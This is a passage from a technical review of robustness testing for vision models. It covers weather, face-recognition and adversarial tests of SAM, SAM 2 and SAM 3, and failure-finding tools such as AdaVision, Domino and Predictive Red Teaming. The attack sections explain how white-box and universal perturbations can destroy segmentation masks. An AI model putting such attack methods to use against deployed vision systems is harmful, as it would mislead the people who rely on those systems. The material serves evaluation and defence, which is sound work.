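Jankowski and colleagues ran SAM on each original photograph without a prompt, kept the largest masks and found the centre of each. They then gave SAM those centres as point prompts on the restyled versions and measured the IoU between the new masks and the original ones.

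| Condition | Without raindrops | With raindrops |
|---|---|---|
| Original weather | – | 0.76 |
| Snow | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Wet road | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Night | 0.70 | 0.39 |

These are the values printed above the paper's charts. Its text swaps the figures for night and wet roads.

The team concluded that SAM is robust to changes in the weather unless they are extreme. They also concluded that raindrops are especially damaging because they alter texture, which SAM relies on more than shape. But raindrops alone did slightly less damage than night alone. Raindrops also hide and distort parts of the scene, so the test can't separate the effect of altered texture from the effect of lost information.

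The bigger problem is that the test used SAM's own masks as the reference, so it measured consistency, not accuracy. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels and SAM's original mask also includes 20 pixels of shadow. If SAM outlines the car perfectly in the restyled photograph, the IoU is 100/120, or 0.83, and the test records a decline. If SAM includes the same shadow both times, it gets a perfect score.

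Some of the decline may come from ambiguous points rather than the weather. A point in the middle of a car could refer to the door or the whole car, so SAM might return a different mask for that point even on the original photograph. The team reports no comparison of masks on the original photographs.

Restyling may also change the objects. An image generator that turns day into night can redraw an edge or add a light. The team acknowledged that this could lead to different masks but considered the effect minor, and did not report checking this. Even perfect restyling can change the correct answer, because snow may hide a kerb or a raindrop may cover a cyclist.

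*PGE-SAM* (2026) reports scores for the original SAM on real photographs rather than images with artificial weather. SAM reached an IoU of 92.3% on 554 photographs taken in rain, fog, snow and varying light, and 78.1% on 2,230 taken in low light. These scores measure correctness because they compare SAM's masks with reference masks. They suggest that darkness is harder for SAM than most weather, but the weather photographs came from a benchmark of prominent objects, which are probably easier to outline than objects in a crowded street.

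Real photographs also rarely show the same scene in two kinds of weather. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) measured how well SAM 3, the 2025 version, detected objects on real roads. On a campus route, its score was 68.9% in fog and 49.6% in good light. Fog is unlikely to improve detection, so the foggy scenes were presumably easier. Restyled photographs keep the scene fixed but may misrepresent the weather, so a convincing test would use both real and restyled photographs.

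### Whether SAM recognises celebrities

For the face test, Jankowski and colleagues chose eight women and eight men from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They arranged photographs of nine people in a three-by-three grid, entered one person's full name as a text prompt and recorded which faces the system marked. They repeated this with the faces in different positions.

If one face in nine is correct, guessing at random gives an average precision of 11.1%. A system that marks every face has the same precision, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 20.0%. The results for Orlando Bloom and Michael Jackson had exactly these scores. The table shows them with some other results.

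| Name in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Burrell | 34.3% | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| Prince William | 32.5% | 68.0% | 43.9% |
| Nicolas Cage | 31.5% | 52.1% | 39.2% |
| Britney Spears | 23.2% | 96.6% | 37.4% |
| Orlando Bloom | 11.1% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| Keanu Reeves | 4.0% | 8.7% | 5.5% |

For Paul Burrell, a former royal butler, the system marked about 2.3 faces per grid and included the right one 81% of the time. Marking that many faces at random would include his about 26% of the time.

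Comparing the model with random guessing is too generous, though, because a first name usually indicates a person's sex. If the grids were random, one containing Britney Spears would contain 3.7 other women on average. A system that marked all the women would have a precision of about 21% without recognising anyone. Eight of the 16 names did better than that, but only Burrell, Prince William and Cage exceeded 30%. Those three results are some evidence of recognition, but apparent age or ethnicity could also have narrowed the choice.

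Any recognition probably happened outside SAM. Jankowski and colleagues used LangSAM, which adds text prompts by connecting SAM to a separate detector, GroundingDINO. GroundingDINO receives the name and the picture and draws boxes, and SAM outlines what is inside them without ever receiving the name. The team acknowledges that the biases could come largely from GroundingDINO and says that it tested the system as a whole. Testing the whole system is reasonable for someone deploying LangSAM, but it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that SAM itself has "undesired knowledge" of faces. Running GroundingDINO alone on the same grids would have shown whether SAM added anything.

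### How an attack on a mask works

Let x be an image, δ a change to its pixels, f(x + δ) the mask that results and Y the mask that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that

minimises L(δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − Y‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

L is the loss, which measures how far the mask is from the attacker's target. The limit ε keeps the change hard to notice. With ε = 8/255, no pixel value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

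With white-box access, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel value would affect the loss. The attacker changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect when they all push the output the same way. Suppose an image has a million pixel values with equal influence on the output. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction that helps the attack, the total effect is a million times the effect of changing one. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only about a thousand times the effect of changing one. Real models are not this simple, but the calculation shows why a model can tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

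An attack on a mask can partly succeed, unlike an attack on a classifier, which either changes the label or fails. IoU measures how closely the mask matches the correct one, but doesn't show what kind of error occurred. A mask with an IoU of 0.8 may be slightly too small all the way round, or it may omit a person's arm.

### White-box and black-box attacks on SAM

Jankowski and colleagues attacked 100 images of single people from SAM's own training data, which they thought might give SAM a slight advantage. They tried to make SAM produce the inverse of its original mask, marking everything except the person, and measured how much the new mask still overlapped the original. This measure can't distinguish an inverted mask from an empty one, because both score zero.

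In the attacks that the paper describes as using text prompts, the text affected only the box. GroundingDINO drew a box for the word "person", and the team kept it fixed so that the attack would affect SAM alone. The team then reused the white-box examples with the prompts "human" and "man". This tested whether an attack still works with a slightly different box, but not whether it works on a model that processes text itself.

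The team tried four attack methods. They adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel at each step, to work on masks. They also developed the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), which changes only the pixels with the strongest influence. They designed it to alter fewer pixels than FGSM and run faster than an older attack that changes one pixel at a time. SIMBA is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help. EBAD uses other models to build an attack that may also work on the target.

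| Method | Access | IoU, "person" | IoU, "human" | IoU, "man" | Mean squared change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted FGSM | White-box | 1.4% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 13 | 11.6 |
| FIGA | White-box | 1.7% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 7 | 254.2 |
| SIMBA | Black-box | 67.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% | 2,927 | 226.4 |
| EBAD | Black-box | 96% | 94% | 93% | 29,549 | 247.6 |

The last two columns are for "person" and use the scale from 0 to 255.

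Both white-box methods destroyed nearly all the masks for "person". FIGA's mean squared change was about half of FGSM's, but it changed some pixels almost from black to white, which might leave visible specks. The team describes the white-box changes as invisible but shows only FGSM examples and reports no test with viewers. FIGA's attacks were also more fragile than FGSM's. They worked less well with the other two prompts, and random noise quickly weakened them, while FGSM's attacks mostly still worked under noise as large as the attack's own changes. The adapted FGSM could also make the mask spell out words, though the team tried this on only a few images because it took many steps.

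The black-box attacks largely failed, though how badly depends on the IoU cutoff for success. SIMBA removed about a third of the overlap on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so some masks probably fell below an IoU of 0.5. But its changes averaged about 54 steps per value (the square root of 2,927), which anyone would notice.

EBAD's figures are hard to believe. Its mean squared change corresponds to about 172 steps out of 255, which would leave little of the original picture, yet SAM's mask hardly changed. An error in the scale of the images could explain this. The team suggests instead that EBAD failed because the models used to build the attack were much smaller than SAM. Either way, two failed methods are weak evidence that SAM resists black-box attacks. Such resistance would offer little protection in practice, because anyone can download SAM's parameters and make a white-box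 attack.

### SAM 2 and its memory of earlier frames

SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024, also works on video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model tracks it using stored information from earlier frames. The model card in *SAM 2* (2024) describes the model as primarily a research tool that can segment and track any object.

At first, SAM 2 seemed much harder to attack than the original SAM. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it with DarkSAM, an attack made for the original model. DarkSAM uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern of small changes that can be added to any image. It cut SAM's segmentation score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. The team attributed the difference to SAM 2's stored prompt and memory, which keep guiding it when one frame is corrupted.

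The team then designed an attack that also disrupts SAM 2's memory by making consecutive frames look unrelated. On three video datasets, it reduced the average IoU of one SAM 2 model to 37.7%, while DarkSAM reduced it to 58.8%. Much of SAM 2's apparent robustness was therefore due to testing it with attacks designed for another model. *Robust SAM* (2025) also extended an attack from SAM to SAM 2, and proposed a defence for SAM that adjusts only 512 of its parameters.

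SAM 2 handles accidental damage to images better than SAM does. *SAM 2 in Robotic Surgery* (2024) applied 18 kinds of corruption to surgical images and found that SAM 2's accuracy fell less than SAM's when both segmented single images. SAM 2's video mode was the least robust, but it was prompted with points and the others with boxes, which may explain part of the difference. *Performance and Non-adversarial Robustness of the Segment Anything Model 2* (2024) found that SAM 2 consistently outperformed SAM on surgical video, including footage with smoke, bleeding and poor light.

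*Robust Promptable Video Object Segmentation* (2026) found that SAM 2's score fell only from 82.2% to 78.7% when video of ordinary scenes was artificially corrupted. But in examples of real footage shot in bad conditions, the model produced noisy masks or lost the object completely.

### SAM 3 and attacks on named concepts

SAM 3 accepts a short phrase such as "yellow taxi" and outlines every match. Because the segmenter itself now takes text, repeating the face test on SAM 3 would show whether it responds to names.

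The model can also fail in a new way, because it estimates whether the named thing is present at all and multiplies every candidate mask's score by that estimate. Suppose a candidate scores 0.9, the presence estimate is also 0.9, and the model keeps any mask with a final score above 0.5. The product is 0.81, so the model keeps the mask. If an attack lowers the presence estimate to 0.5, the product falls to 0.45 and the model discards the mask, even if its outline is perfect.

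Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, used 100 training images to make a universal perturbation for SAM 3. They measured average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over a range of IoU cutoffs and so doesn't depend on a single definition of success. Over five datasets, the average AP depended heavily on the limit:

| Largest change allowed | AP |
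|---|---|
| None | 59.4% |
| 4/255 | 56.7% |
| 8/255 | 18.7% |
| 16/255 | 5.8% |

A tester who tried perturbations only up to 4/255 would have concluded that SAM 3 was robust. Attacking the presence estimate without also attacking the candidates' own scores left AP at 57.3%, although Wang and colleagues present the estimate as a critical new weakness. GRAT, an older attack designed for SAM and models derived from it, reduced AP to 21.8%, almost as low as the new attack did. Much of SAM 3's vulnerability therefore seems to come from something it shares with the earlier models.

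In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) limited changes to 10/255 and scored the results against reference masks. On video with text prompts, their attack reduced SAM 3's average IoU from 68.5% to zero. On three other video datasets, the average IoU under attack was about 7% with point prompts and 35% with boxes. Boxes may reduce the attack's effect because they give the model more information about where the object is.

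The two studies got different results for older attacks on SAM 3. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the attack built for SAM 2 had little effect, lowering AP from 59.4% to 56.8%. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, it reduced the average IoU on images from 81.7% to 11.6%. The second test allowed larger changes and used 1,500 training frames instead of 100 images, as well as different datasets and a different measure. The larger limit alone could matter a great deal, since results changed sharply between 4/255 and 8/255. Each team also adapted the competing attacks itself, and adapting them poorly would make its own attack look better.

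Attacks can also work on a model whose parameters the attacker never uses. Wang and colleagues applied their SAM 3 perturbation unchanged to SAM 3.1, an updated version, and AP fell from 45.8% to 13.7%. This fits the explanation Jankowski's team gave for EBAD's failure, that attacks carry over more easily between closely related models. Keeping a modified SAM private may therefore not protect it if the attacker can download the original. All these attacks require the attacker to edit the digital image itself, not just alter the scene in front of the camera.

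The defences that Wang and colleagues tried did not help much. Combining the answers to several wordings of a prompt reduced AP on clean images to 16.6%, which is lower than the attack had reduced it. Retraining the last part of the model preserved its normal accuracy, but the original attack still reduced AP to 20.8%. A new attack made for the retrained model only reduced it to 32.3%. An attacker could still use the original attack, so 20.8% is the better measure of that defence.

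### SAM 3 in noise, fog and unfamiliar images

*ActiveSAM* (2026) tested a system built on SAM 3 by comparing its output with reference masks on images with four artificial corruptions, each at its strongest setting. One of the datasets was Cityscapes, which also supplied the photographs for Jankowski's weather test.

| Condition | Average IoU, Cityscapes | Average IoU, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
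| Clean | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Fog | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| JPEG compression | 60.8% | 58.2% |
| Motion blur | 59.2% | 54.5% |
| Random noise | 47.7% | 48.5% |

Fog lowered this system's score on Cityscapes by less than six points, while noise lowered it by 25. The results show that researchers can alter street photographs and still score a model's output against the reference masks, at least when the alteration leaves every object in place. They do not show that SAM 3 is more robust than SAM, because Jankowski's team used different conditions and measured consistency.

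SAM 3 did worse in real darkness. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, it scored 26.8% on unlit highways, compared with 50.1% in direct sunlight, although the two conditions were again tested on different scenes.

Unfamiliar images can cause failures without any corruption or attack. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested SAM 3 on aerial and satellite images, using text prompts to specify the objects and no retraining. On a dataset with 20 kinds of object, its average precision was 16.8%, even though the test required an IoU of only 0.5. SAM 3 still scored slightly higher than four other general-purpose detectors, and the study identified text prompting as the main limit for all five.

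## AdaVision: finding kinds of image on which a vision model fails

An average score, such as SAM 3's 16.8% on aerial images, shows that a model often fails but not on which kinds of image. A developer who knows that a detector misses stop signs in snow can collect more snowy photographs or keep the detector off snowy roads. AdaVision is a tool for finding the kinds of image on which a model fails. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues present it in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), and adapted it from a method that two of them had developed for language systems.

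### AdaTest: a language model writes and a person checks

That earlier method, AdaTest, comes from *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* by Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022). Each test is an input with an expectation about the output. One test for a program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative was the sentence "I am a racial minority", with the expectation that the label would not be "negative". Microsoft's commercial classifier failed this test.

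The person starts with a few tests on one topic. GPT-3, the language model in these experiments, receives about seven of them and writes many more. AdaTest runs the new tests through the target model and shows the person the few that fail or come closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, which go into GPT-3's next prompt. Repeating these rounds can lead to a failure in small steps. One tester began with "This is not good", which the target model gave no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the tester reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated 94% likely to be positive.

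Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool that builds tests from templates. Another 24 people, with no technical background, found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they typed every test themselves. They were looking for acceptable political comments that Perspective API labelled toxic. Half were progressive and half conservative, and each also wrote comments on behalf of the other side. Reviewers accepted those comments half as often as comments expressing the tester's own views.

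Ribeiro and Lundberg then retrained models on the failed tests and tested them again. The first repair often caused a new error. After one round on immigration, a model labelled even strongly worded sentences on the subject as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". New failures became hard to find after about three or four rounds on average.

### From sentences to photographs

People and language models can write new sentences in seconds but can't produce new photographs that way, so AdaVision searches for photographs in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures from the web. It searches using CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP gives similar embeddings to a picture and a description that fits it.

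1. The person types a description, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision fetches the pictures with the closest embeddings.
2. The target model processes each picture.
3. The person marks a few results as pass, fail or off-topic. A picture is off-topic if it doesn't match the description or would not occur in the model's intended use.
4. AdaVision selects up to three of the marked pictures, favouring those on which the model was confident and wrong, and averages their embeddings with random weights. It mixes the result with the embedding of the description and fetches the pictures closest to the mixture.
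5. Two small classifiers, trained on the person's marks, sort the new pictures so that likely failures come first.

If t is the embedding of the description, v is the average from the marked pictures and α is the angle between them, the new search starts from

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] v + [sin(λα) / sin α] t,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is close to 1, the search follows the words. When it is close to 0, the search looks for pictures that resemble earlier failures. As in an automated search over prompts, each result affects the next test, but here a person can reject the tests that make no sense.

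GPT-3 has a smaller role than in AdaTest. It suggests new kinds of picture in response to prompts, such as a request to list conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. Descriptions that have already produced many failures go into its next prompt as examples, and the person decides which suggestions to try.

An AdaVision user also decides what counts as acceptable only after seeing the image and the model's output, whereas an AdaTest test includes the expected answer from the start.

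### What 40 testers found

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Each person tested one of three models with AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes, and for the same amount of time with a simpler version that only searched for the words they typed.

| Task | Model | Testers | Subjects | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
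| Classification | ViT-H/14 | 16 | Bananas, brooms | Labelled a kitchen worktop "microwave" when there was none |
| Object detection | Google Cloud Vision | 16 | Bicycles, stop signs | Missed stop signs partly covered by snow |
| Captioning | OFA-Huge | 8 | Kitchens, primary schools | Misidentified oven mitts |

The definitions of failure were strict, which makes the results more convincing. A classifier failed only if it named no object in the picture, and a detector failed only if it found none of the bicycles or stop signs. A caption failed only if it made an error about objects or actions that would badly mislead a visually impaired user.

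Testers found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with the simpler version. The team counted a description as a "bug" if it had at least eight failures for detection or ten for the other tasks. Of the 40 testers, 28 found at least one bug with AdaVision and 16 did with the simpler version. Twelve found two or more with AdaVision, compared with one using the simpler version.

The simpler version lacked GPT-3's suggestions, the sorting and the adaptive search, so this comparison can't show which of them helped. The team tested the adaptive search separately on 12 broad descriptions, such as "a photo of a banana", and it found more failures in the first 100 pictures than a search using only the description.

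A count of failures is also a poor measure of how often the model fails. If a model fails on 5% of pictures of some kind, a tester will find ten failures after about 200 pictures, and AdaVision's search would find them sooner. To show that a description identifies a real weakness, the team needed to measure the failure rate on new pictures.

### Comparison with error clustering

Error clustering looks for weak spots without human help, by grouping labelled pictures that look alike and on which the model makes the same kind of error. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed one such method, *Domino*.

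Domino first uses CLIP to convert each picture into an embedding. A clustering program then looks for groups of pictures with similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. It scores how well a picture fits a group by multiplying

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ.

A low γ produces groups of similar-looking pictures, most of which the model may get right, while a high γ produces groups that share an error but may have little else in common. To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its images, subtracts the average for the whole category and picks the phrase closest to what remains. For a group of bananas in baskets, the subtraction should remove "banana" and leave "basket".

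Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the failing group in advance, for example because they had made one type of picture rare in the training data. The cases included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with two versions of Domino, one that filled in phrase templates and one that used a captioning model. They used six categories (bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles) from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each method produced five groups per category. For each group, the team retrieved 50 new pictures that matched the description and counted the target model's errors.

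| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with phrase templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's descriptions had failure rates 2.2 to 3.9 times as high as Domino's. Testers had developed AdaVision's descriptions on ViT-H/14, but they also revealed failures in ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier. ViT-H/14 still failed on Domino's groups at least five times as often as on generic pictures. The table leaves out between a third and three-fifths of Domino's descriptions, which were nonsense or did not mention the category, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

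In this comparison, AdaVision could search five billion pictures, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures per category. ViT-H/14 gets only about six of those 50 wrong. Domino first split the 50 pictures into 25 candidate groups, then chose five. At its usual setting of γ = 10, the groups contained no errors, so Gao's team raised γ to 40. An author also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six categories. The result is good evidence that a person with a very large image collection finds more than clustering a small test set does, but weaker evidence that people are better than clustering at recognising patterns in the same errors.

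Clustering can still help a person who interprets its output. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to look at groups of pictures on which an object detector had failed and describe where it did badly. The team then checked 180 such descriptions on new pictures. People were right more often when they saw groups from Domino or a similar method, PlaneSpot, than when they saw randomly selected errors.

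But a model doesn't necessarily fail on a group of pictures just because the group is easy to describe. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many pictures in a group matched a person's description and whether the model did badly on pictures of that kind. Different people also often described the same group differently. Gao's team found that Domino's description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" made sense, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it.

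*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for object detectors and segmentation models from a team that includes Apple researchers, tries to avoid this problem without a person. A language model proposes hypotheses about where the target model fails, including some about how objects in a scene relate to one another. A vision-language model then finds the individual objects that fit each hypothesis, so the description comes before the group. A statistical test checks whether errors are more common among those objects, and the method discards the hypothesis if they are not. The vision-language model can still choose the wrong objects, though, and no person marks them as off-topic. The team also published a set of failing groups defined by experts, which other researchers can use to check similar methods against human judgement.

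### Whether retraining removed the failures

Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures, 20 for each of the 30 AdaVision descriptions. For comparison, they retrained another copy on 600 generic pictures of the same six categories. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

| Test pictures | Before | Generic pictures | AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures for the 30 descriptions, LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
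| The same descriptions, Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other weak spots in the six categories | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 control descriptions | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all categories | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six categories in five other datasets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

Retraining on AdaVision's pictures removed about two-thirds of the failures. These pictures raised accuracy by 18.6 points, while generic pictures of the same objects, such as bananas and brooms, raised it by 9.9, so about half of the gain came from seeing more examples of those objects. On ImageNet V2, one of the five other datasets, the generic pictures helped more than AdaVision's.

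The control descriptions were meant to catch repairs that caused new errors. ViT-H/14 had often labelled pictures of lemons next to tea as consommé. A retrained model could avoid this mistake by never answering "consommé", and its overall accuracy on ImageNet would barely change because consommé is one category in a thousand. The team therefore tested the retrained model on pictures of consommé and of other things that the model had confused with the six categories. Accuracy on these stayed about the same. It was 91.3% before retraining and 91.9% after, though a second table in the paper gives the later figure as 91.2%.

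This is good evidence that retraining did no obvious harm, but the team did not then search the retrained model for new failures, as AdaTest does. Ribeiro and Lundberg had found that several rounds of repair were necessary because the first round often broke something nobody had thought to check.

The repair also doesn't carry over to every vision task. With a classifier, the tester knows the right label because they searched for pictures of that thing. With a detector or captioning model, marking an output "fail" doesn't supply the correct box or caption, so somebody would have to add it before retraining.

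### Predictive Red Teaming: forecasting how a robot will fail

Observing an image classifier's mistake takes almost no time, but finding out how a robot performs under blue light or with a higher table takes hours of physical trials. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, tried to predict the results of such trials from edited photographs.

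They tested two policies, which are models that convert camera images into movements of a robot arm. Both had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations to pick up objects on a table, and both succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions. One generated every movement with a diffusion model, much as an image generator makes a picture. The other was a hybrid that used a conventional motion planner to bring the arm close to the object.

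The team chose 12 changes to the scene:

- red, green or blue lighting
- a red, green or blue table surface
- a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle among the objects
- a person standing close to the table
- a different table height

For each change, the image generator Imagen 3 edited photographs from the start of normal trials. It made four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model chose the best one or rejected all four. This left 100 edited images per change.

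The method does not run the policy on the robot, or even simulate its movements. It measures how unusual each edited image looks to the policy. An image's anomaly score is its average distance, in the policy's own embeddings, from the most similar normal images. The team set a threshold so that the share of normal images above it matched the policy's normal failure rate. Then, for each change,

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold.

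With a normal success rate of 65%, about 35 of every 100 normal images lie above the threshold. If 80 of the 100 images with blue lighting lie above it, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues then made the same changes in the real world and ran each policy at least 20 times per change, for more than 500 trials in all. A new table height cut the hybrid's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made little difference. The method had predicted that the table height would lower the success rate much more than the person would.

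| Measure | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predicted and real success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation (1 means the order of the 12 changes was exactly right) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The diffusion policy's error of 0.19 is larger than chance would produce with about 20 trials, although the team describes it as roughly that size. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11, so even a perfect prediction would miss the measured rate by about 0.09 on average, and by less at other success rates. The hybrid's error of 0.10 is therefore close to the smallest that this experiment could detect, but about half of the diffusion policy's 0.19 is probably real error.

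The predictions helped the team decide what to fix. The team collected about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes under which the hybrid was predicted to do worst: blue lighting, a different table height and a blue surface. After retraining, the hybrid's success rates under those changes were two to seven times what they had been. Its success rates under the other lighting and surface colours also rose two- to fivefold, without new demonstrations for them.

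### When the fault lies in the test image

Both methods rely on images that may be misleading. A retrieved picture may not match its description, or the person marking it may be wrong. An edited picture may contain traces of editing that would not appear in a real photograph. In either case, the target model would be marked as failing when the test was at fault. The same could happen with the restyled street photographs used to test SAM.

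AdaVision relies mainly on a person to catch false failures. That person looks at every failure and can mark a picture off-topic. The generic descriptions provide a further check. ViT-H/14 failed on only 1.3% of their pictures, so the people marking them can't have recorded many false failures on ordinary pictures. They may have made more mistakes on unusual ones. At least five of the 30 descriptions concern toys, ornaments or clip art, and whether a classifier is wrong about a toy banana depends on what the classifier is for. Gao and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed.

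Before retraining, ViT-H/14 failed on 27% of the new pictures from LAION-5B and 23% of those from Google Images, so the failures were not limited to one collection. Neither figure is a failure rate for everyday use, because a search engine returns the pictures that best match the query, and nobody knows how often such scenes occur in front of a real camera.

Edited images need different checks. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, the model that chose among the edits received only a short instruction, such as to change the colour of the mat, because the full instruction made it reject too many acceptable images. It might miss an edit that also altered an object on the mat. The editing method also had built-in faults, as coloured light did not change the shadows and the two cameras could show differently shaped versions of the same new bin.

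To see how much the editing mattered, Majumdar and colleagues ran their anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed scenes. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. If unrealistic edits had been the main problem, real photographs should have given better predictions. But the team had only about 20 photographs per change, so chance may have hidden an improvement. Another useful test would be to ask the editor for a change that makes no difference, such as recolouring the pink mat the same pink. If the detector then flags more images than before, it is responding to the editing itself.

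The strongest check is to rebuild the edited scenes in the real world. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which also uses a video model to predict what the robot will do after the first edited image. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies, the predictions ranked the policies accurately under normal conditions. For the best policy, they also correctly showed that an unfamiliar target object hurt performance more than a new background did, and that extra toys on the table hurt it least. But the predicted success rates were consistently too low, so a developer can use the method to decide which change to worry about first, but not to judge whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

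*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the success rates that another video model predicted for six policies and their real success rates. That test started from unedited real images, so it supports the video prediction but did not test the editing.

Even a realistic edit can change the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a recorded robot movement remains valid if a worktop is recoloured, but the same grip may no longer work if a cup changes shape. Some scenes may be impossible for any robot, and failing in them reveals no flaw. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) therefore uses an automated search that varies the positions of objects and cameras, and favours difficult but feasible scenes over those in which the robot always fails.

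Some causes of failure are not visible in an image. A heavy object may look exactly like a light one, so editing a photograph would not show whether the robot could lift it. AdaVision is limited by its supply of images. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not be a suitable source of medical or satellite images and that CLIP probably represents such images less well, so a tester in those fields needs a different image collection and a different way to search it.

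## A hyperspectral soil model tested with Shapley values

AdaVision depends on a person looking at a picture and telling whether the model got it wrong. Nobody can do that with a hyperspectral image, because a colour screen shows only three of its hundred or more bands at a time. Two bare fields may look equally brown but contain very different amounts of phosphorus. A viewer could also easily miss a faulty band in the middle of the spectrum.

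In *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) looked for flaws in EAGLEEYES, a model that estimates four soil properties from hyperspectral images. This is red teaming only in the broad sense of a structured search for flaws, because they had no prompts to write and no attacker to imitate. They calculated how much each input feature contributed to the model's predictions and looked for weaknesses in the results, rather than giving the model difficult inputs.

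EAGLEEYES won HYPERVIEW, a 2022 competition whose prize was the chance to run the winning model on a satellite. EAGLEEYES inspired the model intended for Intuition-1, a small satellite that belongs to the Polish company KP Labs.

### One laboratory value per field

Competitors had to estimate the soil's phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity (pH). *Estimating Soil Parameters from Hyperspectral Images* (Nalepa, Tulczyjew and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers collected the data. On 3 March 2021, an aircraft recorded three farmers' fields in 430 wavelength bands. The competition used 150 of these bands, from blue light at 462 nanometres to the near infrared at 942. Each field became one image, called a patch. The organisers used 1,732 patches for training and 1,154 for testing.

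The reference data came from soil samples. For each field, 12 samples were mixed together, and a laboratory measured each property of the mixture once. Some fields covered four hectares, so a single value could miss a lot of variation within them. The samples were also taken between August and November 2020, months before the flight. If a farmer fertilised a field in between, the laboratory value no longer described the soil that the aircraft recorded.

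The competition compared each model with a baseline that always predicts the average of the training data. For each of the four soil properties, the organisers divided the model's mean squared error by the baseline's, then averaged the results. A perfect model scores 0, and one no better than the baseline scores 1. EAGLEEYES beat 45 other active teams and scored 0.795 when the organisers reran its code, so its squared error was on average about a fifth lower than the baseline's. It explained 15% of the variation between fields in phosphorus and 27% in potassium, with the other two properties in between.

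EAGLEEYES averages each band of the image over the field, then calculates features, which are numbers that describe the resulting spectrum, such as how steeply it rises from one band to the next. The simplest version has 1,200 features, eight for each band. A separate random forest estimates each soil property from these features by averaging the answers of many decision trees.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

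Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here they divide a prediction among the features. Suppose band A alone adds 6 to a prediction, band B alone adds 4, and both together add 8. A contributes 6 if it is added first and 8 − 4 = 4 if it is added after B, so its credit is the average, 5. B contributes 4 or 2, so its credit is 3. The two credits add up to 8, the full effect of both bands.

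With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. For feature i out of p features, the credit is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

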